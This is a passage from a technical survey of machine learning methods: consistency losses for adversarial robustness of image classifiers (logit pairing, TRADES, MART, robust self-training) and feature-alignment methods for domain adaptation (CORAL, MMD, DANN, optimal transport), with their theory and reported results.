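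The search was worth the extra computation. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a consistency loss gave an error of 18.56% with random changes and 14.87% with changes of the same kind found by the search. With all 50,000 labels, the errors were 6.67% for the baseline, 6.30% with random changes and 5.81% with the search. Results were mixed against the Π-model, which also used no image augmentation in this comparison. Virtual adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10 (14.18% against 16.55%) and slightly worse on SVHN (5.77% against 5.43%). These figures are evidence that the method makes better use of unlabelled data. Because they are all errors on unaltered images, they provide little evidence about its resistance to a determined attacker.

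### Adversarial logit pairing and how it failed

Kannan and colleagues did aim at resistance to attack. They noted that ordinary adversarial training assigns a turtle and its attacked copy to the same class, but contains no information that the copy is closer to that turtle than to any other turtle. So they added a penalty on the logits z:

ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x′, y) + λ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported an increase in robust accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%. The attacks were targeted, meaning each tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer, and could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

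A few months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. When the same kind of search ran for longer, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker got the chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% figure was therefore never directly refuted, and nobody outside the team could confirm it.

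Engstrom and colleagues then plotted the loss around individual test images. With logit pairing, the loss surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the image. Gradient-based attacks needed more steps to find adversarial examples on such a surface, but the examples still existed.

This can happen with any penalty of this type, because training only lowers the penalty at the points that the inner search finds. The penalty falls if the class boundary moves away from the image, which protects the model against attack. It also falls if the loss surface bends so that gradients near the image no longer lead towards the damaging changes, but those changes still cause errors. Both outcomes give a low training loss and a high score in a test that relies on the same short search.

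In the original paper, Kannan and colleagues also tried **clean logit pairing**, which pulls together the logits of two randomly chosen unaltered images, usually of different classes. It seemed to protect against attacks on two datasets, which was a warning sign because there is no obvious reason why it should. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained such a model on MNIST. Its accuracy was 62.4% under the standard attack, 44.8% under a single run of a different attack, and 4.1% under a much more thorough version of the standard attack. Rough agreement between two attacks, like that between the first two here, is therefore not enough to trust a result.

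Mosbach and colleagues judged the adversarial version more favorably. The table gives accuracy under their strongest attack when half or all of the training images were attacked copies. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Half attacked | Half attacked, with pairing | All attacked | All attacked, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
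| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped in all three cases when half the images were attacked, and did little or nothing when all of them were. The test used 1,000 images, so the 0.2-point gain in the last row amounts to two images. Clean accuracy in that row fell from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the remaining gains are real robustness or a further effect of the distorted surface.

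An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. Evaluators therefore have to strengthen the attack until the measured accuracy stops falling. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained against single-step attacks to save computation. Their accuracy against single-step attacks can suddenly rise above their clean accuracy, while their accuracy against longer attacks collapses to nearly zero. The first result is suspicious even without the second, because true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Many researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes some that do not need the network's gradients.

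### Deriving TRADES

Zhang and colleagues arrived at their consistency loss differently, by analyzing the components of robust error. In the two-class case, the network gives each image a score f(x), which is positive for turtle and negative for tortoise. The label y is +1 for turtle and −1 for tortoise, so the answer is correct when f(x)·y is positive.

An image counts towards the **robust error** if at least one allowed copy gets the wrong class. There are two ways for this to happen. The network may already be wrong about the original, which is the **natural error**. Or it may be right about the original, but the image lies within ε of the boundary between the classes, so that some allowed change flips the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this the **boundary error**. No image can belong to both groups, so the equation is exact:

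R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because they count mistakes, and a count doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Training instead replaces each count with a smooth or nearly smooth function φ that is never smaller than the count. One example is the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), which is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative.

For the natural error, φ(f(x)·y) does the job, and this is just a task loss. For the boundary error, take an image that the network classifies correctly. An allowed copy x′ is misclassified exactly when its score has the opposite sign to the original's, so that f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative. In that case φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1, whatever positive value λ has. The largest such value over all allowed copies is therefore at least as big as the count it replaces. This gives the bound

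R_rob − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ − R*_φ) + average of max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

where R_φ is the average of φ(f(x)·y) and the stars mark the lowest achievable values. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it leaves the number unchanged.

The second term no longer contains the label. When the network classifies an image correctly, it misclassifies the perturbed copy exactly when its predictions for the two differ, so a consistency loss can be used in place of the boundary error.

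For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy as the task loss and compare whole vectors of probabilities. In the form with KL divergence, which Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, also give, the loss is

CE(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The search for x′ maximises the divergence and starts from a slightly noisy copy of the original image, because the gradient at the original image is zero. Virtual adversarial training starts from noise for the same reason, and its penalty is nearly the same, except that this method has no stop-gradient.

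The derivation explains the form of the loss but gives a weaker guarantee of the result, because Zhang and colleagues omit ψ⁻¹ for simplicity, extend the two-class argument to several classes by analogy, and approximate the maximum with a few gradient steps. Those steps may miss the worst copy, so the value that training minimises can be lower than the true bound.

### The weight β

β is the penalty weight, equal to 1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation. In the earlier example with three kinds of animal, the task loss was 0.357 and KL(p‖q) was 0.085. If q were the prediction for the attacked copy, the total would be 0.442 with β = 1 and 0.867 with β = 6.

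On CIFAR-10, with a fairly small network, Zhang and colleagues found the following.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increases in β improve robustness a lot with little loss of clean accuracy. Between β = 3 and β = 5, clean accuracy falls by about two points for each point of robust accuracy gained. On MNIST, an easier dataset, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

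The usual value of β on CIFAR-10 is 6, though the derivation does not single it out. Zhang and colleagues observed that values from 1 to 10 gave good results, and they used 1 and 6 in their main experiments, with a larger network. With β = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and robust accuracy 49.14%, giving a natural error of 11.36% and a boundary error of 39.50%. With β = 6, the accuracies were 84.92% and 56.61%, giving a natural error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 28.31%. The higher value therefore increased natural error by 3.7 points and reduced boundary error, the share of images classified correctly but close to a decision boundary, by 11.2 points.

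Unlike logit pairing, TRADES lost little robust accuracy when the attack ran for more steps. Its accuracy fell only from 56.61% at 20 steps to 56.43% at 1,000. TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where other teams' attacks had access only to the models' predictions.

### MART and misclassified images

TRADES treats every training image alike, including those the network misclassifies. Consistency alone helps little on misclassified images, since it only encourages the network to give the same wrong answer for the clean and perturbed versions. Zou, Wang and colleagues observe in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that the definition of an adversarial example covers only images the network classifies correctly before perturbation.

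The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) recounts the experiment behind MART. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and selected the 13% of training images it misclassified, along with an equally large sample it classified correctly. They then repeated the training, leaving one of the two groups unattacked. Robustness dropped drastically when they left the misclassified images unattacked, but only slightly when they left the correctly classified ones unattacked.

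MART's loss therefore gives misclassified images more weight:

BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the correct class for the original image. The consistency loss is multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), so its weight is 0.3 if the network gives a turtle the correct label with probability 0.7, and 0.8 if that probability is only 0.2. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − p_k(x′)), where k is the most probable wrong class. The second term grows as the network puts more probability on that class. The task loss here is computed on the attacked copy x′, so it also trains the network to give misclassified images their correct label.

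How much this helps depends on the test. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) retrained all three methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 51.9% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 52.8% | 46.7% |

MART leads plain adversarial training by 2.5 points under PGD but has no lead under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is five points lower. TRADES keeps a lead of 0.9 points under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy 3.3 points lower. MART's lost lead is the same problem as the collapse of logit pairing on a much smaller scale, and it makes gains measured only with PGD hard to trust.

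### Two attacked copies of the same image

Adversarially trained networks also suffer from **robust overfitting**, in which robust accuracy on test images begins to fall partway through training. Many developers stop training early to avoid this. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that more varied augmentation reduces the problem, and then added a consistency loss to make more use of the augmented images.

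They alter each image twice, for instance by cropping and by blocking out a square, and attack each version separately. The loss is the average task loss on the two attacked copies plus

λ · JS( p(T₁(x) + δ₁) ‖ p(T₂(x) + δ₂) )

where T₁ and T₂ are the alterations, δ₁ and δ₂ the attacks, and JS the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also double the logits before the softmax, because adversarially trained networks give rather unconfident predictions. The original image does not appear in the penalty.

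Tack and colleagues argue that the network's predictions for two attacked copies of an image should agree, because attacks tend to push an image towards the class the network is already most likely to confuse it with. For example, a turtle that looks a little like a terrapin should be pushed towards "terrapin" in both copies. The wrong predictions therefore contain information about the image that the label doesn't.

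They compared this with a penalty on the two versions before any attack, as in AugMix. All rows use the same augmentation, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| With consistency between unattacked copies | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| With consistency between attacked copies | 86.45% | 56.38% |

Enforcing consistency between unattacked copies raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by two points. Attacking only one of the two copies also lowered robust accuracy, to 53.20%. The placement of the penalty therefore matters, but the best placement gained only 1.2 points.

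Tack and colleagues also report much bigger gains. With a larger network, robust accuracy rose from 45.62% to 52.36%. For TRADES, accuracy rose from 29.58% to 48.32% under a type of attack not used in training, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. But their main results are for networks at the end of training, when overfitting has already reduced the baseline's robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues instead compared each method at its best point during training. In their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, the method scored 47.7% with a small network, compared with 46.7% for plain adversarial training, and 50.8% with a larger one, compared with 51.0%. The method appears to work mainly by protecting against overfitting, and stopping training at the right moment gives most of that benefit anyway.

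### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Nearly every method so far has lowered clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this trade-off is unavoidable. Points lie on a line, and the correct class alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is more robust but less accurate on clean data.

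The example depends on the correct answer changing within the allowed range. Raghunathan and colleagues object that this does not happen with photographs. The usual changes are too small for people to notice, so a human viewer is both accurate and robust, and an ideal classifier could be too. They also reject the idea that networks are too simple to represent such a classifier, since deep networks can fit even randomly labelled data. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training to a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images.

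They use linear regression to show how correctly labelled extra data can do harm. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, but the model can also use x₂ and x₃. The training set has a single point, (0, 0, 1), with y = 0. Many rules fit it, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 0). Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is off by 0.5.

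Whether this is an improvement depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances 1 and 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The extra point was accurate, but it allowed the model to spread the correction over the wrong direction. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that attacked copies can have the same effect by making a model fit local detail at the expense of the overall pattern.

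Unlabelled inputs can supply the missing information. In **robust self-training**, developers train an ordinary network on the labelled images and use it to label a large unlabelled collection. They then train a second network robustly on both sets. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the second model has no higher error on unperturbed inputs than the ordinary model, and that attacks do not increase its error.

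They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
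| Consistency loss alone on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Both accuracies rose, by 4.5 and 12.7 points for adversarial training. The last row shows an extension of virtual adversarial training that uses no pseudo-labels on the unlabelled images and has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. A consistency loss only penalises unstable predictions, and the pseudo-labels from the ordinary network help keep the predictions correct.

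The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy shrank but did not disappear. With the same unlabelled images, ordinary training still had 4.6 points more clean accuracy than robust adversarial self-training. This gap is compatible with Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation, since half a million images is far from unlimited data, but does not prove that explanation. The trade-off also depends on the kind of alteration. For rotations and small shifts, training on the worst of ten random alterations raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

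The two theories may describe different cases. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved for a simple model that, with unlimited data, the trade-off persists if the allowed changes are large enough to alter the correct answer and vanishes if they are small.

### Letting the representation move

Wang and colleagues blame the trade-off on something else. In their view, adversarial training makes class boundaries needlessly complicated because it treats the attack as noise that the network should ignore. They propose that the network's representation should change along with the input, so long as the final answer stays the same. They call this goal **Robust Alignment**, meaning an alignment between the input and the representation. For every layer, with h(x) as its representation and Δ = x′ − x as the attack, they require

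h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · (h(x′) − h(x)) for every μ between 0 and 1

Applying a quarter of the adversarial perturbation should move the representation a quarter of the way. This definition rules out sudden jumps and bends, but a network whose representation did not move at all would also satisfy it, since both sides of the equation would be zero. The definition therefore permits the invariance that Wang and colleagues argue against.

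They began with an experiment on CIFAR-10, picking out images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening or dropping the training attacks on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness. These results are harder to interpret because the baseline left misclassified images unattacked, which had badly hurt robustness in the experiment that motivated MART.

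The method that follows from this uses weaker attacks on images near a boundary and adds a new penalty. It makes two augmented versions of an image, u and v, attacks both to get u′ and v′, and blends the attacked versions in proportions a and 1 − a. The prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the unattacked predictions:

f(a·u′ + (1 − a)·v′) ≈ a·f(u) + (1 − a)·f(v)

With a = 1, this becomes f(u′) ≈ f(u), an ordinary consistency loss between an image and its attacked copy, so the penalty is largely an extension of the older approach. It compares only predictions, while the definition covers every hidden layer, so a low penalty doesn't show that the representations move as intended.

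The measured gains are small. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.4% and 47.7% for Tack and colleagues' method. These differences are about as large as the spread between runs. The better evidence comes from adding the method to ReBAT, a strong existing training procedure, which raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. Improving both at once is unusual in this field, though Wang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these figures.

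Some models score much higher, and the most robust one that Lee and Chung list from RobustBench, a public benchmark, reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That network is very large, but size is only part of the explanation. Another model on their list scores 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10, an architecture that reached only 51% to 52% with each of the training methods Wang and colleagues used. Gaps of this size are closer to the gain Raghunathan and colleagues got from extra images than to the one or two points that separate the penalties.

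The robustness of large networks is also hard to transfer to small ones. In **adversarial distillation**, a small student network is trained to match a robust teacher's predictions on attacked images, using a consistency loss between the two networks. Lee and Chung found that a teacher with 73.71% accuracy on attacked images produced a student with only 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%. The stronger teacher gave very confident predictions even on attacked images, and its student overfitted.

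## Matching feature distributions between domains

A consistency loss needs paired examples, which are rarely available across two domains. Few patients, for example, have had the same scan at two hospitals. Without target labels, developers cannot even pair examples by class, such as a photo of a turtle with any sketch of one, so they compare the feature distributions of the two domains.

In practice, these methods compare a sample of source features with a sample of target features at each training step. Ganin and colleagues, for example, fill each batch of 128 images with half source and half target images and pass them all through the same network. Researchers mostly measure the difference between the two samples by comparing their covariances or kernel means, training a domain classifier, or computing an optimal transport distance.

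### Covariances

For a layer with d features, Deep CORAL computes its penalty as follows:

1. Subtract the average feature vector of each half from every vector in that half.
2. Compute the covariance matrices C_S and C_T. The diagonal entries are the variances of single features, and the others record how pairs of features vary together.
3. Subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry and add up the squares. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm.
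4. Divide by 4d².

The loss is therefore

(1/(4d²)) ‖C_S − C_T‖²

A source batch with the two-feature vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0) has feature variances of 4 and 1 and zero covariance, so C_S = diag(4, 1). A target batch with (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0) has C_T = diag(1, 1). The matrices differ by 3 in one entry, so the squared Frobenius norm of their difference is 9 and the loss is 9/16 ≈ 0.56.

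If the target batch is instead a copy of the source batch with 10 added to every first feature, the two batches no longer overlap. But step 1 removes the shift, so both covariance matrices are diag(4, 1) and the loss is zero. Sun and Saenko apply the loss to the logits, where such a shift could change every prediction.

The loss can also miss differences in the shape of distributions. For example, a feature that is −2 for half the images and 2 for the rest has the same variance as a bell curve with standard deviation 2. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), a chapter on the method, acknowledges this limitation but reports that CORAL works fairly well in practice.

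CORAL takes little compute when applied to the logits, because with 31 classes their covariance matrix has only 961 entries. The covariance matrix for a hidden layer of 4,096 features would have almost 17 million entries, and a batch of a hundred or so images would give a very noisy estimate of them.

Sun and Saenko also trained without the penalty (λ = 0), using product photographs from Amazon as the source and webcam pictures as the target. The CORAL distance between the domains became at least 100 times larger than with the penalty. Ordinary training on the source can therefore increase the distance between the domains, and one effect of the penalty is to prevent this.

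### Kernel means

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k between the two

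Suppose there is only one feature, with values 0 and 1 in the source batch and 2 and 3 in the target batch, and σ = 1. The average similarity within each batch is 0.803, counting each value's similarity to itself. Between the batches it is 0.222. MMD² is then 0.803 + 0.803 − 0.444 = 1.16. CORAL would give zero here because both batches have the same variance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from another way of writing it. Each kernel corresponds to a function that turns a feature vector into another vector, which may have infinitely many entries. MMD is the distance between the two domains' averages of these new vectors. If the function leaves the features as they are, MMD compares only their means. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

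That guarantee concerns whole distributions, and a batch gives only an estimate. The kernel width also matters. If the target values were 20 and 21, the similarity between the batches would be practically zero and MMD² would be 1.61. It would still be 1.61 at 30 and 31, so the gradient would hardly indicate which way to move the features. A very wide kernel avoids this but is insensitive to fine differences. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) therefore combine several kernels in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*. They apply the penalty to the last three layers of the network, because features in higher layers are more specific to the dataset and task.

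The full formula compares every vector with every other one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size. For 64 source and 64 target images, that is 128² = 16,384 comparisons, or about half as many if symmetric pairs count once. Long and colleagues instead divide the batch into groups of two source and two target images and compute four similarities in each group. This takes 128 comparisons but gives a noisier estimate.

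### A domain classifier

Ganin and colleagues measure the difference between the domains' feature distributions by how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. If the best classifier found has error ε on held-out features, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing, 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time, and 2 when it is never wrong. In the example with source values 0 and 1 and target values 2 and 3, a threshold at 1.5 separates the domains perfectly, so the distance is 2.

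Training a new classifier after every update would be far too slow. DANN trains one alongside the main network:

1. The lower layers, called the feature extractor, compute features for both halves of the batch.
2. The upper layers predict the labels of the source half, which gives the task loss.
3. The domain classifier estimates the probability that each feature vector comes from the target. Its cross-entropy is the domain loss.
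4. The domain classifier's weights move in the direction that lowers the domain loss.
5. The feature extractor's weights move in the direction that lowers the task loss and raises the domain loss.

The last step needs a change of sign, which a **gradient reversal layer** between the feature extractor and the domain classifier provides. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −1. With learning rate μ, the update of the feature extractor's weights θ is

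θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ)

With a plus sign instead, training would make the domains easier to tell apart.

Early in training, the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raise λ from 0 towards 1. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

In a small demonstration of DANN, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one per class, and the target data were similar crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the target data, while DANN classified both domains perfectly. This was a favourable case, with equal class sizes and a moderate rotation.

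DANN can only remove differences that its domain classifier detects. A linear classifier could not separate the two-valued feature described above from the bell curve with the same mean and variance. A larger classifier could, but it may not have learned to do so yet. A domain loss at chance level is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match. DANN is also more complex to train than CORAL. For most image datasets, Ganin and colleagues add a domain classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The feature extractor and the domain classifier push the domain loss in opposite directions, so there is no single loss whose decrease shows that training is going well. Liu and colleagues note that researchers working on fairness and other problems developed similar methods independently.

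### Optimal transport

Optimal transport treats the source features as piles of earth and the target features as holes of the same total size. The distance between the two distributions is the lowest total cost of moving the earth into the holes. With source values 0 and 1, target values 2 and 3, and squared distance as the cost, moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 costs (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 costs (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the first plan is better.

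Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, add the labels to the cost. For source example i and target example j, the cost is

C_ij = μ ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ‖y_i − p_j‖²

where z stands for the features, y_i for the source label written as a vector of zeros and a one, p_j for the network's prediction, and μ here for a weight. Suppose that 0 is a tortoise and 1 is a turtle, and that the network confidently classifies the target value 2 as a turtle and 3 as a tortoise. With μ = 1, each label mismatch adds 2. The first plan now costs 6 on average, and the second still costs 5. The plan therefore moves turtle to turtle and tortoise to tortoise, even though the features have further to go.

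Each training step first finds the transport plan with the lowest cost while holding the network fixed. It then holds the plan fixed and updates the network to lower both the task loss and the plan's cost. The plan pairs source and target examples that the data left unpaired, but these pairs depend on the network's own predictions. The method will therefore pull the target value 2 towards the turtle even if it comes from a tortoise.

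The method needs a table of transport costs for every source–target pair and must solve a second optimisation problem within each training step. It also has to move all the source mass to the target, even when the class proportions differ. If turtles make up half of the source batch but nine tenths of the target batch, and the rest are tortoises, at least four tenths of the mass must move from tortoises to turtles. *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which introduced the version with labels, assumes that some transformation maps the source's joint distribution of inputs and labels to the target's. *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series* (2025) points out that DeepJDOT also assumes both domains have the same set of classes.

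### The bound behind the penalties

These penalties have a common justification in a theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h with two classes,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + divergence + J

Here J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the permitted type can reach. The divergence is the largest difference between the domains in how often two such classifiers disagree. The finite-sample version adds a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

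The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that reaches J.

1. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus the divergence.
3. On the source, they can only disagree where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

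The bound is the sum of these terms. The task loss lowers the first term, and the alignment penalty is meant to lower the second. Nothing in training lowers J, and nobody can measure it without target labels because it includes the target error of h*.

This would matter little if J were a fixed property of the two domains. But J depends on the representation, so the penalty can raise it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input x:

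| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Values of x | Spread evenly from −1 to 0 | Spread evenly from 1 to 2 |
| Positive when | x > −1/2 | x < 3/2 |

A classifier that labels everything between −1/2 and 3/2 positive makes no errors in either domain, so J is 0. Now suppose the representation adds 1 to each source value and subtracts 1 from each target value. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every alignment penalty is zero. But the positives are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so any label a classifier gives a point is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates always add up to 1, and a classifier that makes no errors on the source gets every target prediction wrong.

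Both domains in this example have 50% positives. The failure comes from the way the representation maps one domain's positives onto the other's negatives.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which source labels and unlabelled target data are not enough to tell whether a representation will work on the target. The inputs lie in a square, with both features between −1 and 1. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target inputs fill the other two. An input's label is positive when its first feature is positive, which in the source is the same as its second feature being negative. A representation that keeps only the first feature matches the domains perfectly and allows zero source error, and so does one that keeps only the second. On the target, a classifier trained on the first is always right and one trained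 on the second is always wrong. To choose between them, developers need a further assumption about the domains, for instance that the inputs overlap.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound without J. Its last term is the average disagreement between the correct labelling rules of the two domains. This term is zero if the same input always has the same label in both domains, but checking that also requires target labels.

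A larger divergence can also accompany better adaptation. Ganin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that processing product reviews with a denoising method made it easier for a classifier to tell the product categories apart, yet helped models adapt from one category to another. The theorem permits this because it gives only an upper limit, and J may have fallen.

### When class proportions differ

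Suppose that 50% of scans are positive in the source hospital and 90% are positive in the target hospital. This difference in class frequencies is called **label shift**. If an alignment penalty makes the feature distributions identical, any classifier using those features labels the same share q of scans positive in both hospitals. The source error is then at least |q − 0.5| and the target error is at least |q − 0.9|, so they sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors has q = 0.5 and gets at least 40% of the target scans wrong. At q = 0.7, the minimum error is 20% in each hospital.

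Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²

The distance d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with logarithms to base 2. Y stands for the labels in each domain and Z for the features, and the bound applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions. If 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147, and the two errors must add up to at least 0.073 when the features match perfectly. This bound is much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting, but it also covers features that match only in part, and the minimum error rises as the match gets closer. Zhao and colleagues show that using a separate feature extractor for each domain does not avoid the problem.

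They then trained DANN on three sets of handwritten or photographed digits in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In the four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, and they saw the same pattern on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. But a growing mismatch between classes, as in their one-dimensional example, would also produce such a decline, and the plots do not distinguish between the two causes.

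### Class-conditional alignment and reweighting

One approach is to match each class separately, so that the features of sketched turtles move towards those of photographed turtles. If each class matches but the class proportions differ between domains, the overall distributions remain different, as they should. Because the target data has no labels, these methods have to rely on the network's predicted classes.

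*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version, **CDAN**. It modifies DANN by giving the domain classifier the product of every feature with every class probability. With features (2, 1) and probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the input is the six products 1.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages of these products over a batch reflect which features go with which class, whereas concatenating the two vectors would give averages of the features and predictions separately.

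The number of products grows quickly, reaching 7,936 with 256 features and 31 classes. Above 4,096, Long and colleagues replace the products with a shorter vector computed using fixed random matrices, which approximately preserves the similarities between examples. A variant gives more weight to examples with confident predictions, because an uncertain prediction is a poor guide to the class.

If CDAN's products of features and class probabilities match across domains, the features match too. This is because the class probabilities add up to 1, so summing the products for one feature over all classes returns that feature. The lower bound for unequal proportions therefore applies to CDAN as well. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if the domain classifiers can represent any function and the same rule turns features into predictions in both domains.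 Under these conditions, the predictions add no information to the features. For example, if sketched turtles have the same features as photographed tortoises, the network classifies them as tortoises, and the products match despite the error.

CDAN's advantage must then come from what limited domain classifiers learn in practice. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), which adapts a sound classifier from one recording device to another, reports that CDAN reduced the difference between devices more effectively than DANN. This result is compatible with the proof, but it doesn't show that CDAN matches the true classes.

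The other reply is to reweight the source examples before comparing the domains. Each example's weight is its class's share of the target divided by that class's share of the source. In the hospital example, positives get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negatives get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives, matching the target, so aligning the features no longer forces any errors.

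The target proportions are unknown, but developers can often estimate them. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of positive scans and 20% of negative scans as positive on held-out source data. On the target, it labels 83% of scans as positive. If p is the share of positives there, 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.83, so p = 0.9.

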